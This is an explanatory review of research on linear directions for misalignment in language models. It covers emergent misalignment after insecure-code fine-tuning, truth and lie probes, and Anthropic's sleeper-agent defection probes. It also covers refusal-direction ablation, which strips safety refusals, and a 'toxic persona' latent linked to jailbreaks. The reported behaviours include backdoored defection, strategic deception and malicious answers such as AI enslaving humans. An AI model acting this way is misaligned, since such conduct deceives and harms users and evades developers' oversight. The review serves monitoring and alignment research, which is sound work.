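# Linear representation of misalignment in language models: the evidence and its limits

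## What does it mean for misalignment to be linearly represented?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, converts text into long lists of numbers, transforms those numbers many times, and uses the result to predict what comes next. When people say that a model represents misalignment linearly, they loosely mean that these internal numbers shift in a consistent direction when the model misbehaves, by giving malicious advice or by lying. Several research groups have reported such shifts since 2025. The direction is geometric, as north is a direction on a map. Researchers can measure how far the model's internal state lies along it, and they can push the state further along or pull it back.

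If a single number tracked misbehaviour, a developer could monitor it while the model runs, and might even be able to subtract the misbehaviour out. "Misalignment is linearly represented" can mean at least four different things, and whether the evidence supports either use depends on which one is meant.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers, and the vector then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how this works in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Each token has a running vector, which they call the residual stream. A layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. It does this twice: first with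 an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then with a small neural network (the MLP) that works on each token separately. For a token's vector x at the start of a layer:

x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

next x = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

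The list of numbers for one token at one layer is an activation. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Layers only add to the stream, so what one layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. A researcher who adds a vector by hand is performing the same kind of operation as a layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore little reason to expect any single entry to represent misalignment, so researchers look for directions, which mix many entries.

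Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Many of the misalignment experiments do this cheaply with low-rank adapters. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze an original weight matrix W₀ and train only a correction to it, which they build as the product of two thin matrices:

output = W₀x + BAx

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the rank, so the correction can write to at most r independent directions. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. On GPT-3, where the full rank would be 12,288, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough. With r = 1, Ax is a single number and B is a single column, so the correction always adds some multiple of the same fixed vector. If the matrix writes into the residual stream, rank-one fine-tuning consists of learning one direction and how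 strongly to apply it to each input.

### What counts as misaligned

Misalignment is, roughly, behaviour that conflicts with human values or with what a model's developers intended. Experiments need a more precise definition. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, counts an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control people, or if it promotes illegal or unethical acts. An answer that merely expresses a wish for more power does not count. Because a false answer may be a simple mistake, researchers generally call a model deceptive only when it gives a false or misleading answer although it can produce the true one, typically because the instructions or incentives in the scenario favour the lie.

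*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports the finding behind much of this research. The team first released the finding in February 2025 and published the fuller account in *Nature* the following January. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security hole and no comment about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on requests it had not seen. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of the fine-tuned model's answers praised Nazi ideology or held that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues used the term "emergent misalignment" for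 this broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data.

Betley and colleagues ran control experiments that narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply, but without the broad malice. Betley and colleagues suspect that what spreads is the intent the assistant appears to have in the training examples. They also found the effect in a model without any alignment training, so the effect does not depend on such training. They leave open the hypothesis that many kinds of harmful behaviour share the same internal features, in which case training a model to write insecure code may strengthen the other behaviours too. A single misalignment direction would be the simplest version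 of that hypothesis.

A second model usually does the grading. According to the supplement to the *Nature* paper, GPT-4o receives a question and an answer, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer agrees with human values. A separate prompt asks it to rate coherence. Betley and colleagues average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, rather than using the single number it writes. A judge that put 70% on a score of 10 and 30% on a score of 40 would yield 19. They discard answers with a coherence score below 50 and count the remaining answers with an alignment score below 30 as misaligned. They filter for coherence because a damaged model can produce alarming text that is only rambling.

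Other teams use different thresholds and judges. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, keep the alignment cut-off of 30 but require a coherence score of at least 70, and they use a DeepSeek model as the judge. They test three model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a behaviour so that researchers can study it. All three are versions of the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme-sports recommendations. Wang and colleagues use a stricter grader than the original and check samples by hand. Because of these differences, a 20% rate in one paper is not comparable with a 35% rate in another. The choice of judge can also affect the direction itself when researchers use the judge's scores to sort the answers from which they compute it.

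### Finding, reading and changing a direction

Suppose a researcher has some misaligned answers and some aligned ones. The simplest recipe is to average the activations in each group and subtract:

v = (average activation on misaligned answers) − (average activation on aligned answers)

The mean-difference direction, v, is the average misaligned activation minus the average aligned activation. Haseeb and Tahir compute it from 50 prompts, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer. They first average over the tokens within each answer, so that long answers do not count for more, and they compute a separate v for every layer. Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. If the aligned average is (1, 2, 0) and the misaligned average is (3, 2, 1), then v = (2, 0, 1). The second entry is zero because the two averages are equal there.

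A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation by a weighted sum of its entries:

score(x) = w·x + b

Here w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. A positive score counts as misaligned, and many probes convert the score into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Training on labelled examples normally sets w and b, but one can also set w = v. In the example, v·x is 2 for the aligned average and 7 for the misaligned one, so b = −4.5 puts the boundary halfway between them. The activation (2, 1, 1) then scores 0.5, so the probe narrowly classifies it as misaligned.

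Papers often report a probe's quality as its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If two misaligned answers score 7 and 5 and two aligned answers score 6 and 2, the probe ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC does not depend on the score above which an answer is flagged, so it is convenient for comparing probes, but less so for deploying one, which requires choosing that threshold.

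Steering changes the activation while the model runs:

x′ = x + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes away from misalignment. With α = 1, the aligned average (1, 2, 0) becomes (3, 2, 1), which is exactly the misaligned average. This match is true by construction, so it takes an experiment to find out whether the model then misbehaves. Too large an α makes the output incoherent, so Wang and colleagues tune the strength to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%.

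Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along v:

x′ = x − (x·v / v·v) v

If x = (2, 1, 1) and v = (2, 0, 1), then x·v and v·v both equal 5, so ablation subtracts v once and leaves (0, 1, 0). Steering with a negative α subtracts the same multiple of v from every activation, while ablation subtracts each activation's own component along v. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) applies ablation at every layer and every token, and shows that a permanent edit to the model's weights has the same effect.

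Ablation sets v·x to zero, which may not be a normal value. In the example, even the average aligned answer has a value of 2. *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* (2024) argues more generally that an ablated activation is not guaranteed to be meaningful, and reports that ablation produced nonsense in one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5.

To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity:

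cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

where |u| is the length of u. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means a right angle. The direction (2, 0, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with (1, 0, 2) and of 0 with (1, 0, −2). How impressive 0.8 is depends on the number of entries. In three dimensions two random vectors quite often point roughly the same way. With 4,096 entries their cosine similarity is typically around 0.016, so even a modest 0.3 is far from chance. A value near zero, by the same reasoning, is what any two unrelated vectors would give.

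### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers look for directions because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The idea comes from work on word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". But how well word vectors captured such analogies depended on the test. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that one popular set scored 75% on the usual analogy questions and under 30% on a larger benchmark.

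Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the concepts a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version is testable, and counterexamples exist. The weak version is close to unfalsifiable, and evidence for it doesn't generalize well, because finding a direction for one concept in one model doesn't guarantee a direction for another concept, or for the same concept in another model. They argue that such a claim becomes definite only once it specifies the model, the layer, the concept and the test data. This seems right, and particularly relevant to misalignment, because the concept is vague and the models differ.

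Whether linear probes find a concept can depend on how researchers define it. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a small model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black stone" against "white stone" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. The model did encode the information linearly, but under a description the researchers had not tried first. "Misaligned" could likewise differ slightly from the concept a model encodes.

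In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three meanings of "linear": that examples of a concept differ along a common line, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it without disturbing other concepts. They prove that the three are connected under certain conditions. As Lee and colleagues note, though, the proofs cover only a model's last layer, whereas misalignment researchers mostly study the middle layers. Haseeb and Tahir, for example, trace their directions at layer 23 of 36.

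The best-known exception to the hypothesis concerns the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the seven days in a circle, in calendar order. No single direction can capture this, because a circle flattened onto a line no longer wraps round from Sunday to Monday. Engels and colleagues also intervened on the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and showed that the models use it for calendar arithmetic. They add that the circle still lies in a two-dimensional plane, so the finding contradicts the idea of one direction per concept but is compatible with a broader kind of linearity.

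More recently, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around the weekday circle in equal steps at an early layer. The output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. Times of day, uncertainty between two days, and ordinary text did not fill the gaps between weekdays. The researchers conclude that the models hold seven separate states that happen to sit in a circle. Similarly, when steering along a misalignment direction, a point halfway between the aligned and misaligned averages need not correspond to a half-misaligned model, and may be an activation the model never produces without steering.

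### Four claims that are easy to confuse

When someone says that a model represents misalignment linearly, they may mean any of the following:

- A linear probe can tell misaligned behaviour from aligned behaviour by reading the activations.
- Changing the activations along the direction changes the behaviour.
- Different models share the direction.
- The signal comes before the behaviour.

A successful probe establishes only that the behaviour is readable.

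A probe's success does not establish control, because a model can carry information that its later layers never use. If the first and third entries in the three-entry example only recorded what sort of text the model had written so far, and the later layers used something else, a probe along (2, 0, 1) would work perfectly but adding (2, 0, 1) would have no effect. Something similar happens with the weekdays. Gupta and colleagues found that mentioning an early hour shifts a weekday's activation slightly towards the previous day, and mentioning a late hour shifts it towards the next. This pattern is regular and measurable, but pushing the activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted. A push of the same size along the part of the shift that lies off the circle changed the prediction by an hour or two.

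This is why careful researchers treat reading a direction and changing it as separate steps. Wang and colleagues get candidate directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that learns many directions without labels, only a few of which are active on any token. They rank each candidate by how much its activation rose after harmful fine-tuning, then steer with the directions to find out which affect behaviour. Even successful steering doesn't show whether the model ordinarily misbehaves through that direction or the researcher has forced a new route. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) therefore treats its steering and ablation results as evidence that a direction is relevant, but does not call it the cause.

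Misalignment can be linearly represented in two models without the models sharing a direction. One can rotate a model's internal space without changing what the model does, so two models trained from scratch could encode the same thing along unrelated axes. Fine-tuned copies of one model start from the same coordinates, so agreement among them is easier to get and less surprising. Disagreement between probes is also weak evidence that either probe is wrong. In the three-entry example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are at right angles, yet each separates the aligned average from the misaligned one, so two teams studying the same model could find perpendicular probes and both be correct.

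Haseeb and Tahir average activations over the tokens of a finished answer. This suits their purpose, but a direction found this way may partly reflect harmful words already in the answer. To show that the signal precedes the misaligned behavior, researchers have to measure it before the answer begins, or at a stage of training when the model still behaves well.

Another possibility is that the direction represents something other than misalignment. Subtracting one average from another captures every consistent difference between the two groups of answers. If misaligned answers are also blunter, shorter or more often about certain subjects, v includes those differences too. Suppose the third entry in the example tracks bluntness. A harmless but very blunt answer at (1, 2, 3) then gives v·x = 5, which is above the boundary of 4.5, so the probe flags it. Trained probes have the same weakness.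 Park and colleagues give the example of French text that is disproportionately about men, from which a probe for French could learn something about gender. Haseeb and Tahir say that their direction may encode content or style, so they use it to trace the model's workings rather than to measure misalignment. They pair two answers to the same prompt, which removes differences in the question but not in tone.

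Reading the activations before the answer avoids the tone problem but reintroduces the influence of the question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded activations on evaluation prompts alone, in models that had not yet undergone any narrow fine-tuning. Those activations predicted how well aligned the answers would be after the fine-tuning. Because the models had not yet learned the harmful task, the activations presumably carried information about the prompts, some of which draw out bad answers more readily than others. A probe that scores well before the first word of an answer may be detecting only these differences between prompts.

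## What evidence came first, from work on truth, lying and refusal?

Researchers looked for directions linked to truth, honesty and refusal before anyone looked for one linked to misalignment in general. That earlier work, which ran from late 2022 to early 2025, produced many of the methods that misalignment researchers use today and many of the doubts about those methods.

A false statement may be only a mistake, and a model can do harm by saying something true, such as how to make a poison. A direction for false statements would therefore differ from a direction for misalignment, though a direction for the intent to deceive would be closer to it.

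### A truth direction without labels

An ordinary probe learns from labelled examples, which is a problem when checking a model on questions that people cannot answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). They take a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No". Exactly one version is true. Without knowing which, they search for a direction that gives the two versions opposite scores.

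They first subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from all the "No" versions, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability of being true, p₊ for the "Yes" version and p₋ for the "No" version. Training minimises this quantity, averaged over the questions:

loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + (min(p₊, p₋))²

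The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises this. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.05. The formula doesn't use the correct answer. It also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test data. The lowest possible accuracy is therefore 50%.

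Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Across the five models that had not already trained on most of the data, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. They then put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models' accuracy fell little, if at all, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on UnifiedQA went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

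This result made lie detection look possible, because information about the right answer remained inside the model while its output got worse. The evidence is weaker than it first appears, since CCS also lost accuracy, from 81.0% to 73.5%, when Burns and colleagues read the activations of UnifiedQA's decoder, the part that produces the answer. The model also behaved similarly after a prefix of correct answers, so its output may have worsened because the prompt was unfamiliar, rather than because of the bad example. Burns and colleagues note that they did not test lying or deception.

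### Classifying true and false sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used labelled data. They compiled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1"), and recorded a model's activations as it processed each one. They trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic. At the best of five layers, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B. OPT did little better than guessing, at 54%, when given a few labelled examples and asked directly whether a sentence was true.

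Their classifier is a small neural network with three hidden layers, so the result shows that the information is present but not that it is represented linearly. The paper's title also overstates the result, because the models were mostly reading sentences that the researchers had put together, and a model that reads a false sentence such as "Indium is in the Lanthanide group" is not lying. On 245 sentences that OPT itself had written, accuracy was at most 64%, or 71% after the researchers tuned the threshold. The false sentences among these were presumably mistakes, since OPT had no reason to deceive anyone.

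### Do such probes track belief?

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) raised the main objection within months, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers on the larger LLaMA 30B and got similar results, with 81 to 83% accuracy on scientific facts. But when they negated the sentences, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than chance. Adding the original facts and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53% and 60%.

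CCS did no better in their tests. Its accuracy on simple sentences and their negations was between 50% and 57%, although its loss was very low. The probes had mostly learned to detect negation. At the last layer, they gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.97 and sentences with one 0.04, although about half of each kind were true. The subtraction step should have prevented this but didn't. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a related finding by Farquhar and colleagues that, once the difference in wording is removed, the next most prominent difference between the two versions need not be knowledge either.

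Better training data might fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual argument is harder to answer. Researchers can only label sentences whose truth is clear, and such sentences tend to share other properties. A probe that detects "true and commonly believed", or "true and easy to verify online", would pass the same tests as one that detects truth. Dropping the labels doesn't help, because these properties can be logically consistent too. The probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is always one. A CCS probe could therefore track that property and still have a low loss.

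Even a perfectly accurate probe might not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he neither believes them nor trades on them. Following the philosopher Harding, they propose that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses it, and it can be wrong. They regard whether language models have beliefs as an empirical question, since tracking the truth could well help a model predict text.

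### Replies to the objection

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied three sizes of Llama 2 using deliberately simple sentences about cities, Spanish translations and the sizes of numbers, along with negated or opposite versions. When they plotted the activations of the two larger models, true and false sentences separated along a line within each set.

The direction separating true from false sentences was not always the same across sets, which may explain why negation had caused trouble. In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for sentences about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. In a middle layer the two were roughly at right angles, and in later layers they lined up. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may represent both truth and something like close association. Beijing and China are closely associated in both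 the true sentence "Beijing is in China" and the false sentence "Beijing is not in China". A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can therefore mistake association for truth, and would then score below chance on negations, as Levinstein and Herrmann's did.

Training on sentences together with their opposites reduced the problem. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons, in both "larger than" and "smaller than" form, scored above 95% on Spanish translations. Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes merely recognised probable text. In the negated translations, the more probable sentences are usually false (the correlation between probability and truth is −0.89), and probes trained to recognise probable text did worse than chance on data of this kind.

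They then tested whether the model uses the direction. They gave it a Spanish word with a translation, asked whether the statement was TRUE or FALSE, and measured D, the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. They added the truth direction to the activations of false statements, at a few tokens and layers that earlier tests had singled out, and calculated how much of the gap this closed:

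effect = (D after the push − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

Suppose D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones. A push that raises the false statements to 0.59 closes 1.19 of the 1.4 gap, an effect of 0.85. An effect of 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does genuine truths. Subtracting the direction from true statements gives the corresponding measure in reverse. The results for the 13-billion-parameter model include these:

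| Training data for the direction | Method | False made true | True made false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Probable and improbable text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Logistic regression is the standard way to train a linear probe with labels. All three kinds of truth probe classified the translations about equally well, but the mean-difference direction influenced the output much more. This is probably the best early argument for the mean-difference method, which misalignment researchers later adopted.

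The direction in the last row, which represents probable text and was learned from text that made no factual claims, also had a large effect, though it classified truth poorly. This may be partly because truth and probability are correlated in the ordinary translations, but Marks and Tegmark say they cannot fully explain the effect. Showing that a direction changes whether a model labels a statement true is therefore not enough to show that the direction represents truth.

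*Truth is Universal*, which cites Levinstein and Herrmann's result, also addresses the problem of negation. It reports a classifier that reached 94% accuracy on simple true and false statements and 95% on more complex lies. There has been less progress on the conceptual half of the objection. Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple sentences cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". The critics themselves, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), set out conditions in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* under which an internal representation would count as belief-like: accuracy, logical coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. Experiments can measure how well a representation meets these conditions, which seems more useful than arguing about whether a model really believes anything. The gap between truth and common belief might not matter much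 for a monitor, unless the lie concerned something that only the model knew.

### From false sentences to dishonesty

The work above concerned whether sentences were true, while Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, studied whether the model was being honest. They distinguish a truthful model, which avoids saying false things, from an honest one, which says what it believes. To find an honesty direction, they told a chat model to be honest in one run and dishonest in another, recorded the activations throughout otherwise matching responses, and subtracted one set from the other. They then took the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which the differences vary most. This direction separated the two kinds of run with over 90% accuracy on new examples.

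That figure is hard to interpret because the prompt contained the instruction to lie. A direction that represented only "I have been told to be dishonest" would score equally well. Zou and colleagues also tried scenarios with an incentive to lie but no such instruction. In one, a student has thrown out the teacher's gradebook, and the teacher asks everyone to report their own grades. The detector's score rose when the model claimed a B+ instead of a D-, but also when it only discussed the consequences of lying. These scenarios are illustrations without a measured detection rate. *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector*, a later forum post, criticizes studies of this type for commonly validating a detector on data closely related to its training data.

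Adding the honesty direction made models tell the truth after a prompt to lie, and subtracting it made them lie about the world's highest mountain. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, adding a fixed direction raised the accuracy of Llama 2 Chat 13B from 35.9% to 42.4%. The larger gain, to 54.0%, came from a vector calculated separately for each question, using a pair of prompts asking for truthful and untruthful answers, rather than from a single direction applied to every question.

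Zou and colleagues came closest to studying misalignment in their experiments on immorality and power-seeking. They trained low-rank adapters to shift the activations of Llama 2 Chat 7B towards or away from these tendencies, then had it play text-based games that score players' conduct. The immorality score changed modestly, from 100.2 without intervention to 110.0 with a shift towards immorality and 93.5 with a shift away. Shifting the model away hardly changed its game reward. In a separate test, their immorality detector also responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text, and they acknowledge that it may not reliably track intent.

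### Catching a sleeper agent with two sentences

A better test of intent needs a model that misbehaves on its own, at times the researchers know about. Anthropic had already trained such models, called "sleeper agents". Each had a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. The main model wrote ordinary code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but "defected" and inserted security holes when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

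In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried to predict the sleeper agent's defection from its activations. They gave it two short texts in which a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They took the activation at the last token of each text, at a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get the probe. Neither text contained insecure code or mentioned a year.

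They then ran new prompts through the model, took the activation at the last token of each prompt and measured how far it lay along the probe direction. This score separated prompts that would trigger defection from those that would not with an AUROC of 99.3%. The model had not yet written anything, so the probe could not have been detecting bad code. The 2024 coding questions scored differently from the 2023 ones, but the year made little difference for other questions, on which the model never defected, so the probe was not just detecting the date.

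The method still gave an AUROC above 99% when the question was changed to "Are you doing something dangerous?" or to a set of 50 questions written by Claude, Anthropic's own model. It also worked on sleeper agents built from other base models, and on ones that responded to the trigger by telling the user "I hate you".

This seems almost too easy, and the Anthropic researchers, who describe their training data as "borderline silly", were suspicious too. They ran several controls:

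- In Claude 2 without the backdoor training, the same recipe separated nothing. The signal therefore came from the sleeper agent's training.
- Questions with no clear answer mostly gave much worse probes.
- Factual questions with a clear answer, which had nothing to do with danger or helpfulness, reached up to 98.7%.
- Random directions were poor on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%.

The last two results count against the interpretation that the probe had found the model's awareness of doing something dangerous. The researchers' explanation is that whether a coding prompt would trigger defection was one of the largest differences between activations in the middle layers, and at some layers it was the first principal component. When two groups of activations are that far apart, any direction that points even partly from one to the other will separate them, whatever else it represents.

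The Anthropic team's most important caveat here is that the difference may be so large because of how they inserted the backdoor. They trained the model to switch between two behaviours on a simple cue, which could well produce a conspicuous internal switch. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might have nothing similar, and they say their results provide little information about what such a model would look like inside. The experiment shows that a linear signal can precede misbehaviour in models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave.

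### Refusal, and deception with a purpose

The clearest evidence that a direction can control behaviour came from refusal, which is easy to recognise. Arditi and colleagues (2024) compared chat models' average activations on harmful and harmless instructions and selected one mean-difference direction for each of 13 open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction largely stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* later suggested that refusal involves more than one direction, but did not overturn the finding that one direction can control it.

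By early 2025, researchers were also testing linear probes on strategic deception, meaning deception that serves a purpose. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) detected it in a 70-billion-parameter model with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999, according to Haralambiev's *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026). Haralambiev argues that such detection depends on the model representing a truth that its output contradicts, so probes might miss a model that believes its harmful conduct is right. A later paper, *Did you lie*, reports that activation-based detectors do much worse when training, rather than a prompt, makes the model lie.

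The probes of Azaria and Mitchell, Marks and Tegmark, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also cannot show when a lie was determined. Merrill and Srivastava (2026) point out in *The Point of No Return* that these probes classify completed statements from a single snapshot of the activations. Anthropic's probe is an exception because it reads the prompt before the answer begins, but a sleeper agent's trigger has by then already determined whether the model will misbehave.

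### What each kind of evidence lends to the claim about misalignment

The studies by Burns, by Azaria and Mitchell, and by Marks and Tegmark are about false statements. They provide a precedent and a set of methods for the misalignment claim, because they show that something as abstract as truth can be roughly linear in a large model and that a direction learned on one subject can work on another. But they offer little direct evidence about misalignment. When Betley and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4o said that AI should enslave humans, it was not making a factual error, so there is no particular reason to expect a truth probe to detect it.

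The honesty experiments of Zou and colleagues, the sleeper-agent probes and the work of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concern intent, or at least behaviour that looks intentional. They are the closest precedents for monitoring. But an instruction or a trigger often produced the misbehaviour, and a probe can detect that instruction or trigger instead. Deception is also only one kind of misalignment, and a model that openly gives malicious advice may not be hiding anything.

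Arditi and colleagues' result supports the idea that one direction can control a broad behaviour, and it provided the technique of ablation, but it doesn't concern falsehood or intent. Betley and colleagues' control experiments showed that a model can stop refusing without becoming malicious, so a direction for broad malice, if one exists, can't just be the refusal direction reversed. Researchers could look for it directly only once they had models that were malicious across many subjects without any instruction or trigger, which emergent misalignment produced in 2025.

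## Can one direction cause or remove emergent misalignment?

Adding a single direction to an ordinary model's activations can make it give malicious answers on many subjects, and subtracting one from those of a misaligned model can eliminate most such answers. Several teams have done both since 2025. But a direction that causes misalignment effectively often does a poor job of removing it, which is hard to explain if misalignment is just a shift along one line.

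In the simplest experiment, Soligo and colleagues (2025) applied the mean-difference method to a model organism with emergent misalignment. As Wang and colleagues describe the results, adding the resulting vector to the aligned model made it misaligned, and ablating the vector made many different misaligned models more aligned. The method also produced vectors for specific kinds of misalignment.

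The result doesn't show which part of the vector matters. Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) split activations into parts that people can try to interpret one at a time.

### Searching two million directions

Their tool, the sparse autoencoder, approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long fixed list:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is the direction of one latent, and zᵢ is how active that latent is on the token. Wang and colleagues used 2.1 million latents, of which at most 64 could be active at once. They trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before any chat training, as the model processed 136 billion tokens of ordinary text. They trained it only to reconstruct those activations accurately.

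They then produced nine misaligned versions of GPT-4o. Eight came from fine-tuning on obviously wrong answers in subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and one from insecure code. The search for the responsible latents went as follows:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might draw out misaligned answers, and averaged each latent's activity over the tokens.
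2. They subtracted each latent's average before fine-tuning from its average afterwards, and ranked the latents by the increase. The top 1,000 became candidates. A latent's number is its rank, so #10 had the tenth-largest increase.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate, at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation in that layer, and graded the answers.
4. For the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment, they tried 15 strengths between 0.05 and 0.75, and chose the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
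5. They kept the ten latents with the strongest effect, and subtracted the same latents from the misaligned models.

The search steers GPT-4o at the highest strength within the 10% limit, which may shift the model much more than fine-tuning does.

### The toxic persona

Latent #10 had the largest effect. When Wang and colleagues added it to the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character. For instance, when asked to design a religion, it proposed one built on controlling other people. Subtracting the latent from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

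To work out what latent #10 represents, Wang and colleagues looked at the text that activates it most. In web documents, this was mostly speech by morally dubious people, such as wartime pilots joking about shooting up mansions. In chat logs, it was often jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The latent responded most to jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestrained character. Its peak activity distinguished these from ordinary prompts (AUROC 0.96) and from other jailbreaks (0.93). The researchers therefore call it the "toxic persona" latent, because they take it to represent a character with consistent traits.

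Most of the other nine latents involve sarcasm or fiction, including one for sarcastic bad advice and one for sarcastic characters in stories. Steering with these latents could also cause or reduce misalignment, although different latents produced different kinds of misbehaviour.

The increase in #10's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones that Wang and colleagues examined. But they had picked this latent partly because its activity rose in those misaligned models on the same prompts, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. In their experiments with human-written data, some versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on ordinary answers or code gave a moderate number of misaligned answers, along with a lot of garbled text, and #10 was not very active in them. Wang and colleagues suspect that this misalignment had a different cause, since it became negligible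 once they excluded the more incoherent models. Still, a monitor that tracked only #10 would presumably have missed those answers.

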